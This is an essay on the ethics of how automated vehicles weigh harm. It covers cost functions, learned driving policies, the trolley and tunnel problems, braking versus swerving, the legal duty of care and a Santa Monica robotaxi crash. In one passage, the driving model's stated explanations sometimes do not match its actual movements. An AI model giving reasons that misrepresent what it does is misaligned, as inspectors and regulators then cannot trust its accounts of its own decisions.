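# The ethics of learned decision-making in automated vehicles: how machines should weigh harm to people

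## How a learned driving system decides

An automated vehicle has a driving system that does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

Automated vehicles, like all vehicles, put people at risk, and their makers influence who bears that risk: passengers, pedestrians, cyclists or people in other cars. The ethical question is how the machines should distribute it. This has become harder to settle because many of a vehicle's movements are now chosen by neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Nobody wrote a rule for how much room a trained network gives a cyclist, so an engineer can't change that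 distance by editing one.

The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is designed to drive. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester, Martens and colleagues, 2024) places the concept within the industry's scale of automation. At Level 3 the car does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must take over when warned. A Level 4 robotaxi needs nobody to take over, but it stays within a limited area. The domain is also a legal matter. When Waymo wrote to California's utilities regulator about changes to its service, it cited a statement and map of the domain that the state's motor vehicle department had approved on 21 November 2025.

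### A cyclist ahead and a car coming the other way

An automated vehicle is travelling at 25 mph on a two-lane street, 30 metres behind a cyclist who is doing 12 mph near the kerb. Another car is coming the other way at 25 mph, 120 metres away. If nobody changes speed, all three will draw level in a little over five seconds.

The older way to build a driving system is the modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs. The first, perception, turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. Prediction then estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. A cyclist, for example, will probably keep going straight but may swerve around a pothole. Planning generates possible trajectories (paths with a speed at each point) and picks one. Control turns the chosen trajectory into steering,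 throttle and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second.

The moral weight sits mostly in planning. A common method there is a cost function, a formula that scores every candidate so that the planner can take the lowest score. Suppose the formula has three penalties: for delay, for closeness to the cyclist and for closeness to the oncoming car. Waiting behind the cyclist scores 5 for delay and nothing else. Squeezing past inside the lane scores 4 for closeness to the cyclist. Pulling out over the centre line scores 1 for the cyclist and 5 for the oncoming car. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones:

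| Trajectory | Equal weights | Cyclist penalty doubled | Cyclist and delay penalties doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 5 | **5** | 10 |
| Pass inside the lane | **4** | 8 | 8 |
| Pass over the centre line | 6 | 7 | **7** |

Each weighting selects a different option. The first puts the cyclist in danger, the second makes the passengers lose time, and the third shifts some of the danger to the people in the oncoming car. No setting of the weights is neutral, even if they are all equal. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* places the ethics of the subject in this choice of weights. It argues that it would be absurd to assign the vehicle a moral duty not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

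### The same street with one network

Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor input, such as camera images, into a planned trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the industry as moving towards this design. In a modular system, engineers decide by hand what each stage passes to the next. Joint training removes those interfaces, so the network can use anything in the image that helps.

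A purely learned driving system has no line in a formula marked "closeness to the cyclist". The whole network determines how much room the car leaves, so an engineer who wants a wider gap has to change the training or add a check from outside. Gros and colleagues object to purely learned driving partly because people cannot properly control an aim that nobody has made explicit. However, they also point out that learned systems still need a goal that somebody writes down as mathematics. That formula is used to train the system, not to choose the car's actions on the road.

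One such training method is imitation learning. Engineers show the network a recorded scene, let it propose a trajectory, and measure how far the proposal lies from what the human driver did. They adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference, and repeat this over a very large number of recordings. If the recorded drivers passed cyclists at a distance of one metre, the network will tend to do the same.

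Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function scores the behaviour, adding points for progress and deducting many for a collision and a few for harsh braking. Training adjusts the network's parameters to favour behaviour that scores higher. This works well only if the simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle. Waymo compares training on fixed recordings to stepping into a video replay, where the other cars move but don't respond to what the vehicle does. The reward function shapes the driving policy during training and need not be in the car, unlike a cost function, which the planner uses on the road.

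Imitation and reinforcement learning have different limits. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, argues that imitation ties a system to the quality and variety of the driving in its recordings. DriveZero does not copy human trajectories. Instead, a "teacher" policy was trained by reinforcement learning in interactive simulations built from real driving logs, and a second, camera-only network then learned from the teacher's trajectories. On nuPlan, a standard test of planning, the teacher averaged 93.57 out of 100 and beat a replay of the human driver's recorded path on all three test sets. Human driving is therefore no longer the upper limit by that measure, though the score is a formula that rewards only what its designers chose to count.

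### How makers build these systems now

Waymo's current design lies between the two architectures. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model with a fast part that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower part that interprets the scene. The slower part is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car has room to continue, but the vision-language model provides a signal to turn around. Another component predicts what others will do and generates the car's own trajectory. Training signals flow through the entire model, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features that other software can inspect. Waymo trains the driving system by reinforcement learning in simulation, and its driverless mileage now far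 exceeds the manual driving data it once relied on.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued for this approach. He wrote that driving is full of "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and that such judgements are hard to code. He expects the system to learn them from human data. Waymo's onboard software chief told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record of testing.

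A newer family, vision-language-action models, puts language inside the driving policy. The idea became prominent in robotics. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces it to RT-2, a 2023 system for which Google trained a language model that also handles images to generate a robot's actions directly. *Alpamayo-R1* applies the approach to cars. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then produces a trajectory covering about six seconds, in 99 milliseconds total. For its training data, annotators tied each explanation to a driving decision from a fixed list, which covers the options in the cyclist scene. Waiting is "lead obstacle following", squeezing past is an "in-lane nudge", and crossing the centre line for more clearance is an "out-of-lane nudge".

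An inspector can read the model's stated reasons, but they may not match what it does. Training began with imitation, and a later round of reinforcement learning improved the agreement between the model's stated reasons and its movements by 37%. The two evidently did not always agree, so a stated reason is only evidence about how the model made a choice. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, still lists aligning reasoning with continuous control as an open problem. NVIDIA has nonetheless licensed a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for use in products. It is three times the size of the earlier 10-billion-parameter models, and developers run it in the cloud to train smaller networks that fit in a car. In August, the motor-trade newspaper 中国汽车报 reported in *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026) that popular new cars in China include both end-to-end and vision-language-action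 types.

Some systems still check the network's output against written safety rules. Waymo runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning in it, but the limits it enforces are fixed. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a parallel "classical safety stack", according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion*. Checks of this type only reject options, such as a pass that would clip the cyclist's handlebar. When a tight pass and a generous one are both legal and physically possible, the learned policy determines which one the car makes.

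### Risk in ordinary driving

Philosophers first approached automated vehicles through the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, he was surprised that their meetings focused on how a car should approach a crosswalk. His article in The Conversation, *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, explains why that is a moral question. A car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept walking pace everywhere. Any higher speed trades some of the child's safety for the passengers' mobility.

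A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 involved this trade-off. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by the company's model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison doesn't address whether 17 mph was too fast to begin with, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) on the crash opens an investigation into whether the car used "appropriate caution", given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

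Simple mechanics shows how much a difference of one mile per hour can matter. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Going from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36), and the square root of 253 is just under 16. If the child had appeared at the same distance, a car that began braking at a little under 16 mph would have stopped short. The slower speed would have added about 13 seconds per mile to the passengers' trip. The figures are rounded, and the child might not have appeared at the same distance from a slower car, so the calculation can't settle how the crash should be judged.

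Deciding when to brake raises the same issue. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and may step out. A car that slows for everyone in that position delays its passengers and surprises the driver behind, who may run into it. Waiting until the pedestrian moves keeps traffic flowing but leaves the pedestrian less margin for a mistake.

Human drivers each settle such things in their own way, but an automated fleet settles them the same way in every vehicle, so, as Himmelreich writes, "algorithms become policy". NHTSA put the number of vehicles running the driving system in the Santa Monica crash at 3,067. It has since received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition, opened in October, records the allegation without a finding. If the shared software does cause speeding in school zones, it can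 do so wherever the fleet runs.

### Three ways to judge the choice

Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes. Under utilitarianism, its best-known version, the best action is the one with the best total of gains and losses for everyone affected, counting each person equally. In the cyclist example, this means estimating the likely injuries to all parties and the time lost. A cost function has the same form, a weighted sum, so the approach is easy to code. The usual objection is that a sum ignores who benefits and who is harmed. Saving ten seconds on each of a million close passes adds up to nearly 2,800 hours, which would outweigh one cyclist's broken spine if time were weighted heavily enough against injury.

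Others, called deontologists, hold that people have rights and drivers have duties that a better overall outcome cannot override. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives the example of a right not to be intentionally put in harm's way, and describes a bicycle suddenly entering the car's lane. A utilitarian compares the injuries from hitting the bicycle with those from swerving into oncoming traffic. A deontologist also asks whether the car may shift the danger to people in the other lane who had no part in creating it. All driving endangers others slightly, so an absolute right never to be put at risk would forbid traffic altogether. Deontologists therefore have to say which risks violate the right.

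Contractualists look for principles that everyone affected could accept. In the well-known version by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. This resembles Himmelreich's demand that a city or society agree on how its cars drive, although he means actual political agreement and Scanlon's test is hypothetical. The test compares complaints one person at a time. A cyclist can object to being passed at arm's length and a passenger can object to waiting ten seconds, but the passenger's complaint does not grow stronger because a million others share it. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure the cyclist's complaint by the very small chance of injury she faces before the pass or by the injury she has after a crash. The speed a car may hold beside a row of parked cars depends on the answer.

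## Collisions that cannot be avoided

The choices described so far mostly spread small risks over many trips. In a collision dilemma, the harm is seconds away, every available action harms someone, and different actions harm different people. A car that can only brake does not face a dilemma, however bad the crash, because it has no action that would harm someone else instead. A car with an empty lane beside it does not face one either, because it can move over without harming anyone.

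Writers have given unavoidable collisions outsized attention. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, reviewed 238 scholarly articles and found references to the trolley problem in more than half. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the question of how to program vehicles for crashes has dominated public discussion too, although automated vehicles raise other questions, such as who is responsible for an accident and what happens to people who drive for a living.

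### Trolleys, a footbridge and a tunnel

The British philosopher Philippa Foot published the original version of the trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared this with the case of a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages. He can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person dies and five are saved, yet framing the innocent man seems plainly wrong.

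The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the choice to a bystander, who can throw a switch to divert the trolley. She thought the bystander may throw it. She also imagined a case in which someone could stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. This would also kill one person to save five, but few people accept it.

In the strict sense, the trolley problem is the problem of explaining intuitions that seem to conflict when two such cases are compared (Lawlor, 2022, *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*). The cases need not involve trolleys. Frances Kamm, a philosopher cited in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023), includes the case of a doctor who could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy person who came in for a check-up.

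In 2014, Jason Millar posed the tunnel problem, a version of the trolley problem for cars. An automated car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs across, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Either choice kills one person, so counting lives doesn't help, and one of the two people is the manufacturer's customer. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide. He doubted that designers have the authority to make what amounts to an end-of-life decision for the passenger.

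### Doing, allowing and intending

Philosophers have relied mainly on two distinctions to explain these judgements, and both are easier to assess with an example. Suppose a car is heading for five pedestrians in its lane. It can brake and stay in its lane, but it won't stop in time, or it can swerve into the next lane and hit one person there.

Foot's own explanation was that doing harm is worse than allowing it. She held that negative duties, which forbid harming people, are stricter than positive duties to help them. The judge would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The tram driver kills somebody whichever track he takes, so he has only negative duties to weigh and may choose the smaller harm. Thomson's bystander, however, kills one person if she throws the switch and merely fails to save five if she doesn't. Under Foot's rule, she should leave the switch alone, but Thomson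 objected that throwing it seems permissible.

The rule gives an answer for the car only once someone has said whether the car is like the driver or like the bystander. It seems closer to the driver, because a company put it on the road and its bumper will strike the five. On that view the car does harm either way, so it is permitted to hit the one. Someone might object that a car braking as hard as it can isn't doing anything to pedestrians who walked into its path, but that objection depends on the pedestrians being at fault. It fails if they are crossing on a green signal and the car's brakes are defective.

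A planner also cannot decline to act, as the bystander in the trolley problem can by leaving the switch alone, because staying in lane is as much an output as swerving. Designers who want to treat staying in lane as the passive option need a reason, such as what other road users expect.

The other distinction is between harm that someone intends and harm they merely foresee. The doctrine of double effect can permit causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not using the harm as a means. The tram driver's plan would still work if the second track were empty, but the judge needs his victim to die, and the push from the footbridge works only because the man's body is in the way. Foot thought this distinction played "only a quite subsidiary role" in our judgements, but many others have given it more weight.

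An ordinary swerve passes the test of double effect, because it would save the five just as well if nobody were in the next lane. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Paulo and Kirchmair devised a car case meant to fail the test, which Hölzer recounts in *Enter Technico* (2025), a review of their book. An empty automated car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small automated vehicle carrying one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair judge this to be as impermissible as pushing someone from the footbridge. The parallel isn't exact, because the small vehicle's weight stops the car and the passenger's body contributes almost nothing, so one could still call the death a side effect. Defenders of double effect have long disagreed about how closely a harm must be tied to the means before it counts as intended.

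Nobody can read an intention from a neural network, so engineers would need a substitute for this test. They could rerun a simulated scene with the person removed. If the manoeuvre still achieves its purpose, the harm was a side effect. If the car had been steering into a cyclist because the impact would slow it down, removing the cyclist would remove that benefit.

Thomson changed her mind in 2008. In "Turning the Trolley", she gave the bystander a third option of turning the trolley onto himself. She argued that a bystander who would refuse to sacrifice himself cannot decently sacrifice a stranger. Even one who would gladly die for the five cannot assume that the man on the side track feels the same. She concluded that the bystander must let the five die, but that the driver may still turn the trolley, because otherwise he kills five people himself.

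Hölzer treats her reversal as a precedent for ruling out redirection by vehicles. The reversal supports that conclusion only if the car is in the bystander's position. If the car is like the driver, her later view still permits the swerve. The tunnel case is closer to her third option, since the car could direct the harm to its own passenger, but the passenger would not be the one making that choice.

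### Whether such cases should guide design

Martinho and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind most of this literature in seven steps:

1. Automated vehicles ought to save lives.
2. Extreme traffic situations will still occur once they are on the road.
3. Some of these will require difficult moral decisions.
4. Difficult moral decisions in traffic resemble the trolley problem.
5. The best way to help a car with them is some option x.
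6. Engineers can program x.
7. Therefore they should program x.

A rule for unavoidable collisions might be "injure as few people as possible", "protect the passengers" or "never leave the lane". Philosophers argue mostly about which rule to choose and how closely these collisions resemble the trolley problem. Engineers also doubt that such situations occur at all, and that anyone could program a car to handle them.

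True dilemmas may be rare because they require several conditions at once. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), a driver would have to notice the coming collision early enough to consider alternatives, have exactly one alternative, which also kills someone, and still be able to steer into it. This could happen only in the narrow range of cases where the driver has time to choose but not to stop. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues have likewise argued that these dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

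The World Economic Forum article adds that such collisions never appear in the news. This is weak evidence, because a human driver who swerves usually has no time to deliberate, and afterwards nobody knows what the options were. An automated vehicle records them. Fleets also drive far enough to encounter rare events. Something that happens once in 100 million miles should already have happened about twice in Waymo's 200 million driverless miles.

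Less extreme versions are more believable. Martinho and colleagues cite an example from Noah Goodall in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. No one is certain to die, but the choice affects who faces more danger.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids accepted in 2016 that automated cars would sometimes crash, but argued that these crashes differ from trolley cases in three ways. The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while a car has only estimates of who is there and what an impact would do to them. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, but engineers, companies and regulators decide a car's behaviour in advance, with time to consult, and for every similar situation at once. Trolley cases also leave out legal and moral responsibility, whereas after a real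 crash people would ask who caused the brakes to fail or who wandered into the way.

In 1996, Kamm had already imagined a case closer to the engineer's position. Someone must program a self-driving ambulance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. The programmer chooses a policy before anyone knows who the patients or pedestrians will be. Kamm still sees important differences between this case and the ethics of real self-driving cars.

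Himmelreich thinks that focusing on dilemmas draws attention away from ordinary driving. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) share that concern in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, pointing to daily situations in which people's interests conflict and no course of action is clearly best. Himmelreich also finds the dilemmas close to incoherent, since the car has enough control to select a victim but not enough to avoid one. He further objects that they assume top-down design, in which someone explicitly programs the decision. Engineers can't write the decision into an end-to-end network this way, but they could still include dilemmas in its training, so the objection shows only that the decision is harder to program.

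*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a roundtable (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), argues that the skill that matters is avoiding the dilemma before it arises. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, compares this to teaching learner drivers to slow down on narrow streets in case something appears. Good drivers recognise the "upstream decision points" at which they can still avoid the dilemma. This advice is sound and would eliminate many hard cases. Cars would have to crawl to avoid the rest, and even a crawling car can meet a lorry coming across the centre line.

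Geoff Keeling has written the best-known defence of the trolley comparison. According to Martinho and colleagues, he proposes that philosophers examine the intuitions that simplified cases produce, formulate principles that explain them, and use those principles to guide design. He doesn't want engineers to copy the answer to a trolley case into a car. Lawlor similarly compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments. Paulo and Kirchmair call them a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase they borrow, and argue that realistic detail would hide the moral issue, which they say is "not what the chances are" that the crash will kill somebody.

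Hölzer replies that this would be fine in a seminar, but the book ends by advising policymakers that, among other things, "probabilities matter". His point exposes a weakness in the laboratory comparison. A physicist who leaves out friction knows how to put it back afterwards, but moral philosophers have no agreed method for doing the same with probability. Even if Foot is right that a duty not to kill is stricter than a duty to rescue, it remains unclear whether a 2% chance of killing one person breaks the stricter duty, or how it compares with a 60% chance of failing to save another. A planner has to deal with choices of that kind, which the trolley cases exclude by design.

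Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, claims that trolley cases have a direct and an indirect use. The direct use is by analogy. A swerve that saves many people resembles the bystander's switch, so it is permissible, while using someone as a barrier resembles the footbridge case and is not. The indirect use is to filter moral theories, since a theory that cannot account for the trolley judgements should not guide the programming of cars. The filter is only as reliable as those judgements, and it would have excluded Thomson's 2008 view that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

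Since his paper with Smids, Nyholm has come to see more value in comparing real crashes with trolley cases. He now thinks the comparison can hardly fail to be useful, because listing the differences clarifies what matters in the crashes. He is right about this, since the differences he lists (uncertainty, advance planning and responsibility) are a better guide to the design problem than any of the trolley cases. But this makes the trolley problem useful only as a contrast, which is a smaller role than Paulo and Kirchmair want for it.

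### Braking as the default

Because of the uncertainty, Hölzer proposes that a car in a crash scenario should brake by default and not take evasive action. He introduces an imaginary engineer called Technico to argue the point. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg.

Technico argues that swerving adds unknowns, because the car moves towards people whom its sensors may have missed and who do not expect it. Current systems cannot always tell how many people are present, so a car following a rule to save the larger group may act on a wrong count. Leaving the road is worse, because the surface changes, the car is harder to control, and it may hit obstacles or roll over. Braking reduces the speed of any collision that follows, even if the car has misjudged the situation.

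United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, with a person as backup, already takes a similar approach. As Hölzer summarises it, the car may make an evasive manoeuvre only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably. The second condition alone rules out the standard dilemma swerve, in which the car saves five people by hitting one. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, but Hölzer argues that the difference hardly matters in an emergency, because a request to take over moments before impact serves no purpose.

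He also claims that braking fits the rules Paulo and Kirchmair themselves recommend, which include reducing risk, obeying traffic law, saving the greatest number and limiting active interference. Braking fits most of these rules, but it conflicts with saving the greatest number whenever the larger group is straight ahead. Paulo and Kirchmair present the preference for saving the greatest number as perhaps the most important finding in their book.

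Braking in lane by default exposes whoever is in front of the car or close behind it to harm, and spares the people alongside. In towns, the people in front will often be pedestrians and cyclists. Hölzer defends braking only "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed". A car that could reliably predict the results of a swerve would have less reason to stay in its lane.

### The duty of care

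Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford think the law settled most questions about unavoidable collisions long ago. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* by D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), they describe driving as a social contract. Its terms include the traffic code, court rulings, jury instructions and the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Every driver owes every other road user a duty of care. The paper's first principle is that an automated vehicle may not violate its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

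The car may still break traffic rules, such as by crossing a solid line or exceeding a speed limit, if a collision is imminent, no lawful action would prevent it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anyone else. Courts have allowed human drivers similar flexibility. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court accepted that a driver may leave the lane when that is prudent, for example to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. A 1959 Californian ruling goes further and treats swerving as part of ordinary care when it is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that only braked could therefore fall short of the care the law expects of a human driver.

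D'Amato and colleagues translate this into three zones around the car. The outermost zone is for ride comfort, and the car may brake unpleasantly when another vehicle enters it. The middle zone is the duty-of-care envelope, the minimum distance that counts as reasonable given the speed, the surface and the type of road user. The innermost zone is the collision envelope, at or just beyond the bodywork. Anyone who breaches the duty-of-care envelope, or is about to, becomes an "imminent hazard". The planner does what it can for that person, but it may not plan a path that brings anybody else inside the duty-of-care envelope.

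Their example is a pedestrian who suddenly steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns. If someone is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. The planner never compares the two people's injuries, because under the principles any collision counts as harm, regardless of severity.

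The paper doesn't discuss the tunnel problem, but its requirement that a manoeuvre end in a safe state implies an answer. Swerving into the rock face wouldn't end in a safe state, so the car would brake while continuing towards the child.

In an interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes defends the rule by arguing that the conflict should stay with the person who created it. He adds that calculating everyone's injuries instantly would be practically impossible, and that a maker who designed a car to take one life to save five would probably face significant liability. If the road worker, the oncoming driver and the person on the pavement follow traffic rules, a car governed by this rule will not deliberately bring them into someone else's crash, whereas a harm-minimising car might.

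Ignoring severity makes the rule simple but can make it harsh. Suppose the car could save the pedestrian's life by squeezing past the oncoming vehicle and scraping its wing mirror. The principles forbid that, and even a near miss that enters the other vehicle's envelope. D'Amato and colleagues are aware of part of the problem. They warn that an overly generous envelope would remove useful escape routes, and they don't claim that their principles guarantee the best outcome.

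The rule also does not settle some cases. If two pedestrians step out from opposite kerbs, both are imminent hazards, and a duty owed equally to each cannot determine which one the car should steer away from. If a tree falls or the car's own brakes fail, nobody outside the car created the conflict, so it does not naturally belong to anyone.

A deeper disagreement is about whether meeting legal duties is enough ethically. D'Amato and colleagues hold that, on a social-contract view, a car that meets its legal duties has met its ethical ones. But courts developed those duties for people who react in a second or less, often by reflex, while a manufacturer has years to plan. Nyholm and Smids's point about planning time is a reason to doubt the proposal, because someone with years to prepare might owe more than someone with a second, just as a hospital owes more to an accident victim than a passer-by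 does.

### Three pedestrians and a road worker

The two proposals and the trolley cases lead to different conclusions when braking injures more people than swerving. Suppose three people run into the lane of a car travelling at 45 mph. Once the system has reacted, they are 20 metres ahead, and a road worker is standing 40 metres away in the adjacent lane, which is closed for repairs.

On a dry road, hard braking slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second. From 45 mph, the car would need 29 metres to stop. It has 20, so it hits all three people at 25 mph.

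Alternatively, the car can steer for the first 20 metres. This takes one second and, with the same grip, moves the car about 3 metres sideways, enough to clear the group. The car then brakes over the next 20 metres and hits the road worker, also at 25 mph. The calculation leaves out the grip needed to straighten up, to keep the comparison simply between injuring three people and injuring one at the same speed.

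Anyone trying to minimise injuries must swerve. Foot's rule for the tram driver permits swerving, and so does double effect, since the rescue does not depend on the worker's presence. Regulation 157 forbids it, as do D'Amato and colleagues, because the worker is not part of the original conflict. Hölzer cannot defend braking here by saying that it reduces harm, at least while the car's information is correct.

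The result changes if the information is sometimes wrong. Imagine that the car occasionally registers three people where there is only blowing plastic or a trick of the light, with the worker standing in the next lane each time. A car that brakes for plastic injures nobody. A car that swerves for it hits the worker. The table counts injuries for every real emergency, under a rule that the car always follows:

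| False alarms for each real emergency | People injured if the rule is to brake | People injured if the rule is to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 11 |

The swerving rule injures more people than braking once there are more than two false alarms for each real emergency. When real dilemmas are extremely rare, even an excellent detector may produce more false alarms than true ones, so the rarity that critics cite to dismiss dilemmas strengthens the case for braking. The threshold rises with the number of people in the road. With ten, swerving would injure fewer people until false alarms outnumbered real emergencies by nine to one.

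Missed detections support the same conclusion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told the roundtable in 2021 that his team had tested a commonly used vision system on video with a little visual noise added, and that it failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing for long stretches. A car with that weakness might swerve at the road worker because it detected no one in the closed lane. Cars that also have lidar and radar have other ways to detect him.

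The example also separates the two reasons for staying in lane. Hölzer's depends on the car's errors, so better sensors could reverse it. D'Amato and colleagues would have even a car that never made mistakes stay in lane to protect the road worker, although two more people would be injured. Whether that is right depends on how strong a claim the worker has not to be drawn into the collision. Many who accept the rule would hesitate if there were thirty people in the road instead of three.

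### What developers say

The companies building these vehicles rarely discuss dilemmas. In June 2020, 66 companies held Californian permits to test automated vehicles, and Martinho and colleagues obtained 86 business and technical documents from 29 of them. They found no trolley cases in the documents. The closest statement came from Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles. Nuro said that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could prioritize people and occupied vehicles over its own contents. Sacrificing goods to protect people isn't a dilemma, and Martinho and colleagues suspect that Nuro could be frank because its vehicles carry no passengers.

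In these documents, the companies accept that crashes will continue. Toyota wrote that no automated driving system "is likely to prevent crashes entirely". Others wrote about testing "edge cases" in simulation and slowing down where something blocks the view. Mobileye, then part of Intel, described choosing a speed low enough to avoid hitting a child who emerges from behind a parked car. The Santa Monica crash shows how difficult this is.

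Companies write such documents for investors, customers and regulators, and the researchers included only those they could download as PDFs. What the documents leave out therefore reveals little about what engineers discuss internally. The omission may partly reflect legal advice. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies favour whichever design carries the lowest risk of liability, and a published rule about whom to hit would help plaintiffs.

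In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth. He argues that an automated car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it is unable to prevent the accident. The French motoring site doubts this, with good reason. Toyota and Nuro said their own vehicles could get into such situations, and a Waymo car failed to prevent the accident in Santa Monica. Twohig could more easily defend the claim that cars seldom have to choose between victims.

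Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was asked in an interview whether society would accept a death involving a robotaxi. *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), a Streetsblog USA article that discusses the interview, presents her as willing to accept some deaths to prevent others. It questions why anyone should make that trade instead of creating a future in which no one dies. The trade is between the people a whole fleet might kill and those it might save, so no single car faces it.

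Gerdes is more sympathetic to the industry. He told Stanford HAI that manufacturers generally reject the idea of choosing victims and would say that they program cars to be safe. But he considers it fair to ask what the car would do in a dilemma, because it will do something, whether anyone designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. A company can find out by running the case of the three pedestrians and the road worker in a simulator, which developers already use to test situations too dangerous to stage on a road.

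## Risk as expected harm

In the example of the three pedestrians and the road worker, the positions were exact and the impacts certain, but a real planner has only estimates. It might put the chance of hitting a cyclist at 2% if the car passes now and at 0.1% if it waits. It must also estimate how badly a collision would injure her. Engineers in this field usually multiply the probability of a collision by the severity of the injury and call the result risk.

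### From outcomes to probabilities

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that automated vehicles would crash even if every part worked perfectly. Traffic brings unpredictable objects close together at very different speeds, and a fast car has little room to manoeuvre. Better sensors and algorithms can't remove that danger, so a car has to rely on a probability model of what others will do and avoid the riskier situations. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall added that human drivers will not be able to oversee the car's decisions about which risks to accept and who bears them.

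The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word "risk", including an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking) and its probability. Here it means the expectation value, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Mathematicians have calculated such values since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only after an influential study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

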